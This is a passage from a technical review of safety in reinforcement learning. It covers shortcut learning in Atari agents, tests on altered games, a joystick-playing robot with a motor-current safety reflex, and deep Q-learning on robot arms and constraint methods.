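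Fine-tuning is a weak answer for safety, because the agent still has to run into a new hazard to learn about it.

### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. Agents have mastered the game since 2013. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that some agents master it without relying on the ball's position.

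Researchers built an agent whose decisions a person can follow. It receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as distances, and picks its action with a decision tree. By reading the tree for Pong, they discovered that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down after the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their heights was 0.996. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and predicting it from the opponent's height leaves a typical error of

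$$45 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}$$

A paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can be off by up to about 8 pixels and still hit the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle is more reliable to follow.

If the ball is at height 100, the opponent's paddle is at 102 and the agent's paddle is at 140, moving towards the ball's height and moving towards the opponent's height are the same action, with the same reward and the same next screen. A DQN learns only from screens, actions and rewards, and either rule can win nearly every point, so training gives it almost no reason to prefer one rule over the other as long as the two heights stay close.

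Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 60 and stops moving. The ball bounces off a wall and arrives on the agent's side at height 150. An agent that follows the opponent waits at 60 and misses by 90 pixels.

Delfosse and colleagues tried this change and another, in which the opponent kept playing but was invisible. With the opponent hidden, PPO agents scored no better than random players. The researchers report a similar collapse for DQN agents but give no scores. Hiding the opponent's paddle makes the screen unfamiliar, which could also confuse an agent. The stationary opponent is a cleaner test because every object looks as it did in training.

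Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, later measured the effect of the stationary opponent on DQN. This opponent was easier to beat because it no longer moved while the ball travelled towards the agent. However, DQN's average result fell from +19 to −15, or from winning about 21–2 to losing about 6–21. A random player averages −20.6, so the DQN could still return some balls.

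Common inspection methods had not exposed the shortcut. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, marked the ball and both paddles for both PPO and DQN agents, but did not show how the agents used each object. Someone using such a map to check an agent would probably have concluded that it was tracking the ball.

The researchers could easily remove the shortcut once they knew about it. When they deleted the opponent from the list of objects, the readable agent learned to play well with or without a visible opponent. Delfosse and colleagues report that rewarding an agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball also ended its reliance on the opponent. Comparing scores in the original game would not reveal this benefit of reward shaping, because agents trained with and without the added reward both win there.

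### Agents and people in altered games

The altered versions of Pong belong to a collection introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). The games' source code is not public, so the collection's creators change a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. To stop the opponent in Pong, for example, a program keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value while the ball is moving towards the agent. By 2025, the collection had more than 224 variations of 33 games.

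Blüml and colleagues used it to test six kinds of agent on 17 games. The agents were DQN, three descendants of DQN, PPO, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game at once. They had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and played the altered ones without further learning. The researchers focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so that a lower score would point to a flaw in what the agent had learned.

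The researchers recruited people online to check that the changes were easy to cope with, and the final analysis included 128 of them. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 | −2 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
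| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 | 198 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 997 | 674 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 19 | −15 | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 238 | 287 |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 | 50,838 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

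To compare games with different scales, the researchers subtract the score $R$ of a random player from each score $M$ and calculate the relative change:

$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In an altered version of Pong, DQN's lead over a random player fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a drop of 86%, while people's lead rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%. Across the 15 games in the human study, people improved in 13 and did worse in two, while the agents lost most of their lead over a random player in most games. When all the cars in Freeway stood still, people's score rose from 18 to 36 and PPO's fell from 31 to about 7, possibly because the agent was waiting for the cars to pass.

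The comparison with people is uneven because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks were frozen. People also always played the altered game last, after half an hour of practice. They started from a low level, too. In Pong, they lost badly in both versions, and even the impaired DQN did nearly as well.

The average drop is also unrepresentative because, for the human study, Blüml and colleagues chose variations in which most agents did worse and people were expected to cope. Other variations did little harm. Colouring all the bricks in Breakout red left DQN's score about the same, and making the flying enemies in Star Gunner stationary raised its score about fourfold.

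A low score in an altered game doesn't always mean the agent learned a shortcut. Kangaroo's designers wanted the player to climb to a captive joey, but the player can score more by punching monkeys. If the monkeys are removed, an agent that learned to punch them has nothing left to do, even though it had learned what the score rewarded.

Still, none of these objections explains why moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels cut DQN's score by almost 90%. People barely notice the change, and it hardly affects play.

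The kind of agent made some difference. IMPALA's score in Pong fell only from 9 to 6, though it lost more than half its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games. Two PPO agents that saw the objects but not the background still won at Pong by about 12 points. They could see the opponent, so agents that can see it don't always learn the shortcut. Agents that receive a list of objects mostly coped with changes of colour, but still did worse when the way a game works changed.

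### Lower scores and broken rules

In these studies, Farebrother, Delfosse, Blüml and their colleagues measured how well agents played, not how often they broke a safety rule. An agent's score doesn't show how often it breaks such a rule. In Freeway, a chicken that never steps into the road scores nothing and never gets hit. DQN lost almost all its points in a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, where hardly anything could harm it.

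Violations of a rule about lost lives would be easy to count. Counting would be harder for rules that depend on pixel detectors, which may fail when the game changes. An experimenter would have to check the detector in every altered version before trusting the count.

The score results still give reason to doubt that learned constraints would hold in altered games. A DQN learns from penalties through the same network and Q-values as it does from the score, so it could learn to avoid a danger by relying on an irrelevant cue. The Blocker of Saunders and colleagues could have the same weakness, since it too learned from one version of a game. If it had learned where the barriers in Space Invaders usually stand, moving them could cause it to block the wrong shots.

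A shield that looks ahead in the emulator should work better, because the emulator would simulate the altered game correctly, but the shield would still need a working detector. A shield with a learned world model would at first make predictions based on the original game.

### Training on many versions

These agents may have failed because they had seen only one version of each game. If training includes many versions, a rule that works in only one of them earns less reward, so training favors more general rules. In Pong, if some training games had a stationary opponent, an agent that followed the opponent's paddle would lose those games.

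Evidence suggests that variety in training helps. In 2019, Cobbe and co-authors at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Agents that trained on more levels did better on unfamiliar ones, although they still did worse on these than on their training levels, even after training on 16,000. Those agents were not DQNs, and Atari games offer much less variety. The 48 games with more than one version in ALE have 414 versions in total, an average of fewer than nine per game. Farebrother and colleagues also tried methods that train an agent on several tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, but got no positive results on these games.

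CoinRun also shows that varied training levels can fail to teach the intended goal. The agent is supposed to reach a coin. The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end, so training did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. Delfosse and colleagues describe a later experiment in which other researchers moved the coin, and the trained agents ignored it and ran to the end.

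Training on many versions of a game protects a constraint only if those versions make any false cue the agent might use unreliable. Blüml and colleagues believe that if an agent trained only on the original game can solve enough variations, it has probably learned the intended task, but they warn that future agents may overfit to the HackAtari variations too. To keep the test meaningful, experimenters would have to leave some variations out of training. They would also have to think of the relevant ones, and nobody had thought of the Pong opponent as a false cue until an interpretable agent revealed it. Some variation occurs naturally in real robots, since even two of the same design differ slightly.

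## A robot that plays Atari with a real joystick

Every Atari agent described so far played inside a computer. In 2026, Javed and colleagues had an agent see the game through a camera and play it with a real joystick. They wanted a cheap, durable machine for studying how robots learn, and they did not test their agent against any safety property. Their experiments still help judge whether results from emulated games would hold on a robot, because they show how much a robot's actions are delayed and what happens when a trained policy is moved to a nearly identical machine. The robot also has a fixed safety rule that protects its motors regardless of what the agent has learned.

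### The joystick, the screen and the camera

The robot, called the Robotroller, operates an unmodified Atari joystick with three small servo motors. One pushes the stick left and right, another pushes it up and down, and the third presses the fire button. The motors go to preset positions for each of ALE's 18 actions.

A Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, runs ALE and shows the game on a five-inch screen at 60 frames a second. It reads the joystick's electrical signals as a console would. It also surrounds the game with AprilTags, square patterns that software can easily recognise in a camera image. Four of them mark the corners of the game, so the software can crop and straighten the picture wherever the camera is.

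Two more tags encode the agent's reward. One shows whether the latest reward was 0, 1 or −1, and the other changes each time a new reward arrives, so the agent can count two equal rewards in a row separately. The first tag has only three possible values, so the display clips rewards as a standard DQN does. An experimenter who wanted a penalty of 4 for breaking a rule would have to add another tag or subtract the penalty in the learner's software.

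A webcam films the screen 30 times a second and sends the images uncompressed, which reduces the delay. A desktop computer runs the learner and sends commands to the motors. The Robotroller's purchased parts cost about $400, and a home 3D printer makes the rest in around 12 hours. Javed and colleagues say the system costs under $1,000, but they don't break down the total, so it is unclear whether it includes the desktop computer.

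An earlier version used a modern remake of the Atari console, and software had to read the score from the picture. Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), written for a talk by the company's founder, the game programmer John Carmack, say that this was, surprisingly, the trickiest part of the project. The team dropped Yars' Revenge, which hides the score most of the time, and Berzerk, which moves it around the screen. Detecting safety violations through a camera would probably be at least as hard, because an overheated gun, for example, shows up as a patch of colour instead of digits.

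### A game that does not wait

In an ordinary Atari experiment, an agent that takes a second to choose a move plays as well as one that takes a millisecond. On the robot, the game advances 60 frames in that second. Javed and colleagues call this setting real-time reinforcement learning. In *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots* (2022), Yuan and Mahmood had also pointed out that the real world does not pause while an agent learns.

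Even the order of the program's steps matters, because updating the network between seeing an image and acting on it would delay the action. Javed and colleagues therefore use a scheme proposed by Travnik and co-authors in 2018, in which the agent sends each action as soon as it chooses it, then updates the network before the next image arrives. This works only if the computer is fast enough. According to Keen Technologies, good implementations of the classic algorithms can make 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, but some newer agents that learn from less experience are orders of magnitude too slow.

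The action still arrives late, because the screen, the camera and the motors all take time. To measure the delay, Javed and colleagues displayed a tag that stood for an action and timed how long the robot took to recognise it and move the joystick so that its wires carried the right signal. They repeated this 30 times for each pair of starting and target positions they tested. Most averages were close to 165 milliseconds, and the shortest was 123. These delays are comparable to a human reaction time, but they don't include the time a neural network needs to choose the action.

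At 60 frames a second, this delay lasts

$$0.165 \times 60 = 9.9 \text{ frames}$$

or about as long as the 10-frame window that Giacobbe and Kroening used to define a shallow property. In the emulated version of Double Dunk, a program that looks 10 frames ahead can see that the player is about to step off the court and change the action in time. On the robot, the joystick would not move until about 10 frames after the program had seen the danger, when the player would already be over the line.

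To keep the same margin, the program would have to look about 20 frames ahead. The first 10 would add no choices to the search, because commands already sent determine what the joystick does in that time. But the program would have to predict those frames correctly, including when each earlier command takes effect. This comparison is only arithmetic, and nobody appears to have tested a shield or any of the 43 properties on this robot. The network's own computing time would also lengthen the delay.

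The delay may especially hurt shields that rely on a learned model. Keen Technologies found that most classic algorithms without such a model tolerate added delay fairly well, with scores falling quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the best recent agents did much worse. Their models predict what happens immediately after an action, and that prediction is wrong if the action has not taken effect yet. The slides for Keen Technologies' talk, *Research Directions*, list world models among the methods that perform poorly. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield looks ahead in a world model, so it might have the same weakness. The talk materials report no scores, so they don't show how large the effect is.

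Keen Technologies says that building the expected delay into the model recovers much of the lost performance, but regards this as avoiding the problem. A model with a fixed delay would also be slightly wrong whenever a movement took more or less time than usual.

### What the learner keeps from DQN

The learner on the robot keeps DQN's replay buffer, target network and random moves. It also keeps DQN's usual pace, choosing a new action for every other camera image, or 15 times a second.

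The robot makes a random move with a fixed probability of 1 in 64, or about once every four seconds. This is much less often than in the work of Mnih and colleagues, who kept the probability at 1 in 10 for most of training. According to Keen Technologies' notes, even a small chance of a random move severely limits the score in many games. In Breakout, one move in the wrong direction can lose a life when the ball is coming in fast.

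The biggest change is that the network receives the agent's recent actions as well as the picture. Because the joystick moves some time after a command is sent, the picture alone does not show what is about to happen. Two Pong screens may look identical even though the agent has already sent a command that will move the joystick up in one case and down in the other. The available moves then have different values, but a network that received only the screen would have to give both cases the same estimates.

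The network represents each action by its vertical direction, its horizontal direction and whether the button is down, so "up" and "up and right" share most of their code. It keeps a running average of these codes, weighted toward the most recent actions. Unlike a DQN, which outputs a Q-value for every action at once, this network outputs a single number for a given picture and action history. Presumably the agent computes this number with each possible next action added to the history, then picks the action with the highest number.

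The agent's visual input also differs from a DQN's. The agent shrinks each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels, keeps the colours and blends the image into a running average. A moving ball should therefore leave a faint trail that shows its direction, whereas a DQN gets the direction from a stack of four separate screens.

The targets also look further ahead. Where a standard DQN uses one reward, this learner adds up the rewards from 12 camera frames before it relies on an estimate:

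$$y_t = \sum_{i=0}^{11}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^{12}\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+12},a';\theta^-)$$

Twelve frames last 0.4 seconds, more than twice the response time. Suppose a command leads to a reward eight frames later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 12-step target for that command immediately includes about 0.92 of the reward. With one-step targets, the reward would have to be passed back through the estimates for eight successive frames, and for the first five of these the command would not yet have moved the joystick. The longer target probably makes it easier to learn from delayed actions, though Javed and colleagues do not compare the two kinds of target on the robot.

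The robot's agent discounts future rewards by 0.99 per camera frame, or 30 times a second, while an ordinary DQN with the same factor discounts 15 times a second. A loss five seconds away therefore counts $0.99^{150} \approx 0.22$ times as much as an immediate one, compared with $0.99^{75} \approx 0.47$ for the DQN. This makes the robot's agent less sensitive to slow dangers such as the falling oxygen supply in Seaquest.

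For each update, the learner draws 16 experiences, the four most recent and 12 at random from the buffer. An accident therefore affects its estimates almost immediately, whereas a DQN with a million stored frames might not draw it for some time. But this doesn't help preserve accidents from long ago, so the agent could still forget a danger it had learned to avoid.

### Learning six games on the robot

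In the first experiment, the agent learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo from scratch. Javed and colleagues ran each game four or five times with the same settings, and each run lasted about five and a half hours. The runs took around 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

The agent improved at all six games, and its progress was similar from run to run. Five and a half hours of experience is about 1.2 million game frames, only 0.6% of the 200 million in a standard DQN training run. Learning directly on a robot at this scale is therefore feasible, at least for simple games.

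How well the agent plays is harder to say. Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step since the start of training:

$$\bar r_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i$$

This measure includes every mistake the agent made while learning. A similar average of safety costs would suit the aim of limiting violations during training. But readers can't compare these averages directly with published Atari scores, which are totals per game. In Pong, the average stays below zero for the whole run, but it includes the early hours, when a beginner loses almost every point, so the agent may no longer have been losing by the end.

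The team had to repair the robot several times before it could run without interruption. In earlier versions, screws came loose, plastic gears wore out and a plastic connecting piece broke, so the team added thread-locking glue and switched to metal parts. The claim of weeks of use without mechanical failure applies to the improved design. The conference version thanks two people for finding a weak spot in a part that "repeatedly broke", but does not name the part.

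### The high-current reflex

Once the robot had become reliable, the joysticks started to wear out. This was surprising, since people use them for long periods without trouble. Javed and colleagues traced the wear to the way the motors moved. Each servo has a built-in controller that compares the motor's position with its target and computes a control signal from the error $e$:

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

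The first term grows with the current error, the second with the error accumulated over time, and the third with how fast the error changes. The factory settings used only the first term, with a large $K_P$, and the stick jerked from one position to the next. The researchers lowered $K_P$, added a small $K_D$ and relied mostly on a large $K_I$, which made the motion smoother.

The new settings caused a different problem. If something stops a motor short of its target, the error stays the same but its accumulated total keeps growing, so the second term is twice as large after two seconds as after one. The motor draws more and more current until it shuts down and someone has to restart it by hand.

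To prevent this, the team added a "high-current reflex". A program continually checks the current in each of the three motors. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamperes in either direction, the program sets that motor's target to its present position and turns off its torque for one millisecond. The agent has no control over this rule and cannot learn to get around it.

The reflex resembles a shield, but it reacts to a current that is already too high instead of predicting one. It therefore can't keep the current below the limit at every moment, and only has to cut it before any damage occurs. It can do this quickly because it reads the motors directly instead of waiting for the camera, so the 165-millisecond response time does not apply to it.

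Unlike a penalty or the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues, the reflex also works from the start of training, because it does not have to learn from accidents or human labels. The agent may still trigger the reflex repeatedly, because it receives no penalty for sending another command that pushes the motor against the same obstacle.

The evidence for the reflex comes from using the robot. After the team changed the motor settings and added the reflex, the robot ran for weeks with the same joystick and little wear. Javed and colleagues do not report how often the reflex intervened, and they did not run a controlled comparison with a robot that lacked it. Still, the reflex acts directly on the known cause of the fault.

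The researchers suggest that similar reflexes could make other robots suitable for this kind of learning. That is plausible where a simple sensor can detect the problem and stopping the motor will prevent damage, as when a motor pushes against a jammed joystick. It would not work for a fast-moving car, because a current sensor would detect a collision only after it had happened, and cutting the power would not stop the car in time. The reflex also protects only the robot, so the agent can still crash or drown in the game.

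### The same policy on a second robot

Javed and colleagues tested whether the slight differences between two robots of the same design matter. They trained agents on the six games for six hours and saved the resulting policies. They then tested each policy on the Robotroller and joystick it had learned with, and on another Robotroller with another joystick.

The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games. The drop was largest where moves had to be timed precisely. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

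A small difference in timing can explain such misses. Suppose the paddle moves 4 pixels per frame and the agent releases the joystick so that the paddle will stop level with the ball. If the second robot takes three frames (a twentieth of a second) longer to release the stick, the paddle overshoots by 12 pixels. It can be off by only about 8 and still hit the ball. Unlike the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, this agent has recognised the ball and chosen the correct direction, but it still loses the point.

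If the robot made no difference, the original one would come out ahead in all six games only about once in 64 times, so the result is unlikely to be pure luck. But the mismatch between robots may not have caused all of the drop. The second robot might have been slower or less precise, which would have made any policy do worse on it. Training other policies on the second robot and testing them on the first would have settled this, but Javed and colleagues do not report such a test. They also changed the robot and the joystick together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

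In Pong and Kangaroo, Javed and colleagues let the agent continue learning after the switch. Its performance dropped at first and then improved. They conclude that robots need to adapt after deployment to perform well. The results fit that conclusion, although they did only two or three runs per game, and some of the improvement might have come from additional training regardless of which robot was used.

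Further training on the new robot has the same drawback for safety rules as fine-tuning in an altered game, because the agent learns from its mistakes there. Javed and colleagues measured rewards but not rule violations, so whether rules break as easily as scores fall remains untested. A rule that depends on split-second timing is presumably at risk for the same reason as paddle control in Pong.

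### Policies trained in simulation

Many roboticists train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to a robot, which saves time and wear. Javed and colleagues did not try this, but they suggest as future work training policies in the emulator for hundreds of millions of frames and testing them on the robot. They expect the difference between simulation and a robot to be larger than the difference between two copies of the robot.

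*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot* (undated), a personal project that is not peer-reviewed, tried the transfer with different hardware, using a general-purpose robot called Stretch 3 and an arcade joystick to play Pong. The robot needed about 300 milliseconds to return the stick to neutral, much longer than the Robotroller needs to respond.

To simulate the delay of a real joystick, the project held the old action for several frames, sent "no action" for several more and only then applied the new one. Another common method makes every action wait in a queue for a fixed time, and Keen Technologies recommends it to other researchers as an easy first test. The project's objection is that if an agent alternates between "up" and "down", the queue only delays the instant reversals, whereas a real stick stays up for a while and then travels through neutral. Keen Technologies'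 slides support this objection, since they also mention that the path from one joystick position to another can cause problems.

Results depended heavily on how predictable the delay was. The table gives approximate scores in simulated Pong, where a perfect score is 21, and the training steps needed.

| Delay in simulation | Final score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3 million |
| Constant | 18 | 50 million |
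| Random, based on about 1,100 measurements of the robot | 14 | 500 million |

A descendant of DQN was one of the two best algorithms when the delay was constant, but the policies trained this way did not work well on the robot. Only PPO learned to play when the delays were random. It trained for 500 million steps, which would have taken more than six months on the real robot at 30 steps a second, and this is a strong practical reason to use simulation.

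On the robot, the PPO policy found a position from which it could win while hardly moving. The transfer succeeded in one sense, but a policy that hardly moves rarely has to time its moves, so the result is weak evidence about games or safety rules that require quick reactions. The project also gives no score for the physical games.

No independent replication of the Physical Atari experiments appears to have been published by early October 2026, though little time has passed since Javed and colleagues were due to present them at a conference in Montréal in August. Other researchers are also interested in learning directly on hardware. *The Open Ant*, published in July 2026, describes another robot for this research, with an overhead webcam that tracks markers to compute the reward. Its learning experiments are designed to produce positive results within an hour, and the robot is reported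 to give repeatable results with several algorithms. It does not test whether the Atari results hold on other Robotrollers.

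## Deep Q-learning on robot arms

The Robotroller moves a joystick between preset positions, so its agent chooses from a short list of actions. A robot arm can move any distance in any direction within its reach, and it can damage whatever it touches. Two older projects tried deep Q-learning on arms. In 2015, researchers in Queensland trained a DQN on a simulated arm and then connected the network to a real arm. In 2018, a team mostly from Google trained a related system on real arms from the start. Neither project reported how often its robots broke a safety rule.

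### A DQN trained on a simulated arm

Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Control*, made reaching for a target resemble an Atari game. They wrote a two-dimensional simulator of three joints in a Baxter robot's arm. Their DQN had the same design as the Atari one and received images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It had nine actions, three for each joint: increase the angle, decrease it or hold it. One step turned a joint by 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees.

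The reward was 1 if the tip of the arm moved closer to the target, −1 if it moved away and 0 if the distance stayed the same. A round ended when the last three rewards added up to less than −1. This reward shaping keeps only the direction of each change in distance, so it has the same weakness as a clipped potential. A large step away receives the same −1 as a small one, and an agent could in principle collect points without settling on the target.

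Five agents trained under increasingly varied conditions for 4.75 to 6.5 million steps each. The table gives their success rates over 200 simulated rounds, where success meant bringing the tip within 16 cm of the target.

| Agent and training conditions | After 3 million steps | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixed starting pose, clean images | 51.0% | 36.5% |
| B: as A, with image noise | 49.5% | 13.5% |
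| C: as B, with random starting poses | 36.0% | 13.5% |
| D: as C, with shifted images | 19.5% | 14.0% |
| E: as D, with varying arm lengths | 19.0% | 27.0% |

Four of the five agents got worse with further training. Zhang and colleagues suspect the reward was the cause, because it was based on changes in distance, while they judged the agents on reaching the target. Their explanation is plausible, though a DQN can also lose a good policy for other reasons.

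They then gave agent B, as it stood after 3 million steps, control of a real Baxter arm. They hung a white sheet behind the arm, filmed it from the side, and cropped and masked the pictures to resemble the simulator's. The arm never reached the target, no matter how they adjusted the camera.

A second test showed that the camera images, not the motors, had caused the failure. The same agent controlled the same arm, but the simulator generated its input images from the robot's measured joint angles. The success rate was consistent with the one in simulation. Agents D and E had trained with shifted images, but Zhang and colleagues did not report trying them on the robot, so it is unclear whether more varied training would have helped.

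A learned safety component, such as a Blocker or a cost predictor, could also fail to recognise a hazard on camera if it were trained on simulated pictures, just as this agent failed to find its target. A follow-up, *Modular Deep Q Networks for Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (2016), returned to the same task with a webcam and a network built from modules. The network describes the scene by the arm's joint angles and the target's position, which researchers can measure directly, so labelled training images are easy to collect.

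### Grasping with seven real arms

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used simulation only to try out ideas, and trained the policies they ran on robots entirely on real grasps. Seven arms, each with a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera, tried to pick objects out of bins. To learn this single skill, the arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, in about 800 robot hours. That is close to the 926 hours of play in an ordinary DQN training run.

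An attempt earned 1 point if the gripper ended up holding an object above a certain height, and each step before the last subtracted 0.05 points. In a test with only images as input, this penalty raised the success rate from 53% to 63%. Lowering the discount factor, another way to encourage quick grasps, reduced the success rate to 28%.

Random movements would almost never have produced a grasp. The robots therefore started with a script that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, and switched to the learned policy once that policy succeeded in half its attempts. During later data collection, they still took a random action one time in five.

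In the final test, each robot made 102 attempts to grasp objects that had not appeared in training. A policy trained only on the stored data succeeded 87% of the time. After 28,000 more grasps with the current policy, the rate rose to 96%, compared with 78% for an earlier system. The new grasps added only 5% to the data, but Kalashnikov and colleagues think they helped so much because they included the current policy's own mistakes.

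As a safety rule, the robots had hard limits on their workspace that kept the gripper from colliding with its surroundings, whatever the policy had learned. The limits also prevented some grasps, because small objects rolled into corners where the gripper could not pick them up. Kalashnikov and colleagues do not report how often the policy pushed against these limits or how often a grasp damaged something, so the 96% measures only skill.

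Zhang and colleagues showed that a policy can work in simulation and fail completely on a camera image of nearly the same scene. The contrast between 0% and 96% does not show that training on real robots is always better, because the two projects also differed in their tasks, algorithms and amount of data.

### Choosing among continuous actions

A DQN can control a robot arm only if it has a small set of actions. *3D Simulation for Robot Arm Control with Deep Q-Learning* (2016) used 14 actions for a simulated arm with six joints and a gripper. At each step, the agent could move either the gripper or one joint, and a joint moved by one degree. If all seven parts could move forwards, move backwards or hold still at the same time, there would be $3^7 = 2{,}187$ actions. With ten speeds for each part, there would be ten million.

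In QT-Opt, an action specifies a movement in three dimensions, a rotation, whether to open or close the gripper, and whether to stop. Dividing each of the four continuous quantities into ten levels would already give 10,000 combinations. A DQN would need an output for each, and it would have to learn from experience that neighbouring actions have similar values.

QT-Opt's network instead rates one candidate action at a time, as the Robotroller agent's does, so the system has to search for the action with the highest value. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws 64 candidates at random, keeps the best six, fits a normal distribution to them and draws 64 more from that distribution. The system evaluates 128 candidates for each decision.

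Suppose the only choice is how far to move the gripper to the right. The six best candidates in the first batch are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 cm. Their mean is 4 cm and their standard deviation is about 1.3 cm, so most of the second batch falls between 1.4 and 6.6 cm. This lets the search compare distances in that range much more finely.

Training needs the same search, because the target contains the value of the best next action. QT-Opt uses two target networks:

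$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s', a^*\big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a} Q_1(s',a)$$

Taking the lower of two estimates counteracts the tendency of Q-learning to overestimate the value of actions. In a test on stored data, this method had a success rate of 81%, compared with 63% for ordinary double Q-learning. It required a lot of computing power, with up to 1,000 machines used only to calculate targets.

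The search can also miss the best action. If the six best candidates lie on two objects with a gap between them, the fitted distribution is centred on the gap, where a grasp would fail. Its spread is wide, so some of the next candidates will probably land near an object, but the best action may not be among them.

For safety, the main difference is that a designer can no longer cross forbidden actions off a list. The search could achieve a similar effect by discarding every candidate movement that breaks a rule before it picks the best six. This would be easy for a limit on the gripper's position, because the position follows directly from the proposed movement. It would be harder for a rule against spilling a drink, because someone would first have to predict what each movement does.

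### What an emulator supplies and a robot lacks

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulation: learning from old logs, learning from little data, large action spaces, safety constraints, hidden information, poorly specified rewards, the need for explanations, the need for fast decisions, and delays. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) states that nearly all of these affect a robot arm. It also reports that two leading algorithms failed quickly on simulated tasks built to combine several of the obstacles, even when each obstacle was mild.

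Atari experiments avoid most of these obstacles because the emulator supplies five things.

- **Free failure.** A lost life costs nothing. A robot has no separate training environment, so its exploratory actions have consequences.
- **Resets.** An emulator restarts a game in a moment. QT-Opt's robots could drop an object back into the bin, but people still replaced the objects every four hours during working hours, and nobody can drop a broken glass back unbroken.
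- **Saved states.** A program can return to the moment before a violation. A robot cannot.
- **Exact labels.** A detector can read the emulator's screen, score and lives without noise. QT-Opt judged each grasp by comparing two camera pictures, and of 28 grasps it marked as failures in the final test, three had succeeded.
- **A few discrete actions.** A joystick has 18, so a program can try them all.

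Labels for violations are especially hard to obtain. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that violations are usually rare in a system's logs, and that operators often assume a constraint without stating it.

The next table shows which of the five each safety method needs. The last column is partly a judgement about what could work, since researchers have tested few of these replacements with the same method.

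| Method | What it takes from the emulator | What could replace it on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Free failure, resets, exact labels | Accidents in simulation; sensors that detect contact or force |
| Potential-based shaping | Free failure and resets, since it forbids nothing | Training in simulation; measured positions for the potential |
| Intrinsic fear | Free failure, resets, exact labels | Simulated or recorded accidents |
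| Human blocking, then a Blocker | Resets near each hazard; a known safe substitute among a few actions | Ratings of predicted clips; a stopping manoeuvre |
| Check from 30 starting states | Exactly repeatable resets, free failure, exact labels | Many test runs and a statistical limit |
| Shield solved in advance from a safety automaton | A few discrete actions and a simplified game | Equations of motion and limits on joints |
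| Bounded-prescience shield | Saved states, exact labels, a few discrete actions | A physics model or a learned one |
| Shield with a learned world model | Free failure, resets, exact labels | Recorded examples of failure; labelled images; a tested backup manoeuvre |
| Lagrangian penalty | Free failure, resets, exact labels | Training in simulation, with a separate filter on the robot |
| Constrained DQN | A few discrete actions, each marked safe or unsafe | A search that discards unsafe candidates |
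| Extra loss for rejected actions | A few discrete actions and a system that rejects some | The limits already built into the motor controller |
| Reward learned from preferences | Free failure and resets while people judge the agent | Clips from simulation or a world model |
| Pessimistic estimate of a learned reward | Recordings of bad play as well as good | Staged failures in simulation |
| Training on varied versions | Free failure, resets and many altered games | Simulations with randomised physics and images |
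| High-current reflex | Nothing | It already runs on a robot |

Simulation is the most common replacement in the table. It restores the ability to fail without damage and to reset, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that it can also have drawbacks.

### How robot researchers enforce constraints now

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the learned policy but corrects its commands before they reach the motors. When engineers know how an arm moves and what its limits are, they can calculate the correction from equations, so the robot does not have to learn those limits from accidents.

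One such method, ATACOM, appears in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024). In the simplest case, a robot moves along a line and must not pass a wall. Let $\mu$ be its distance from the wall. The method chooses a function $\alpha(\mu)$ that is zero at the wall and grows with distance, such as $e^{\beta\mu}-1$. If the agent asks for a velocity $u$, the robot receives

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u$$

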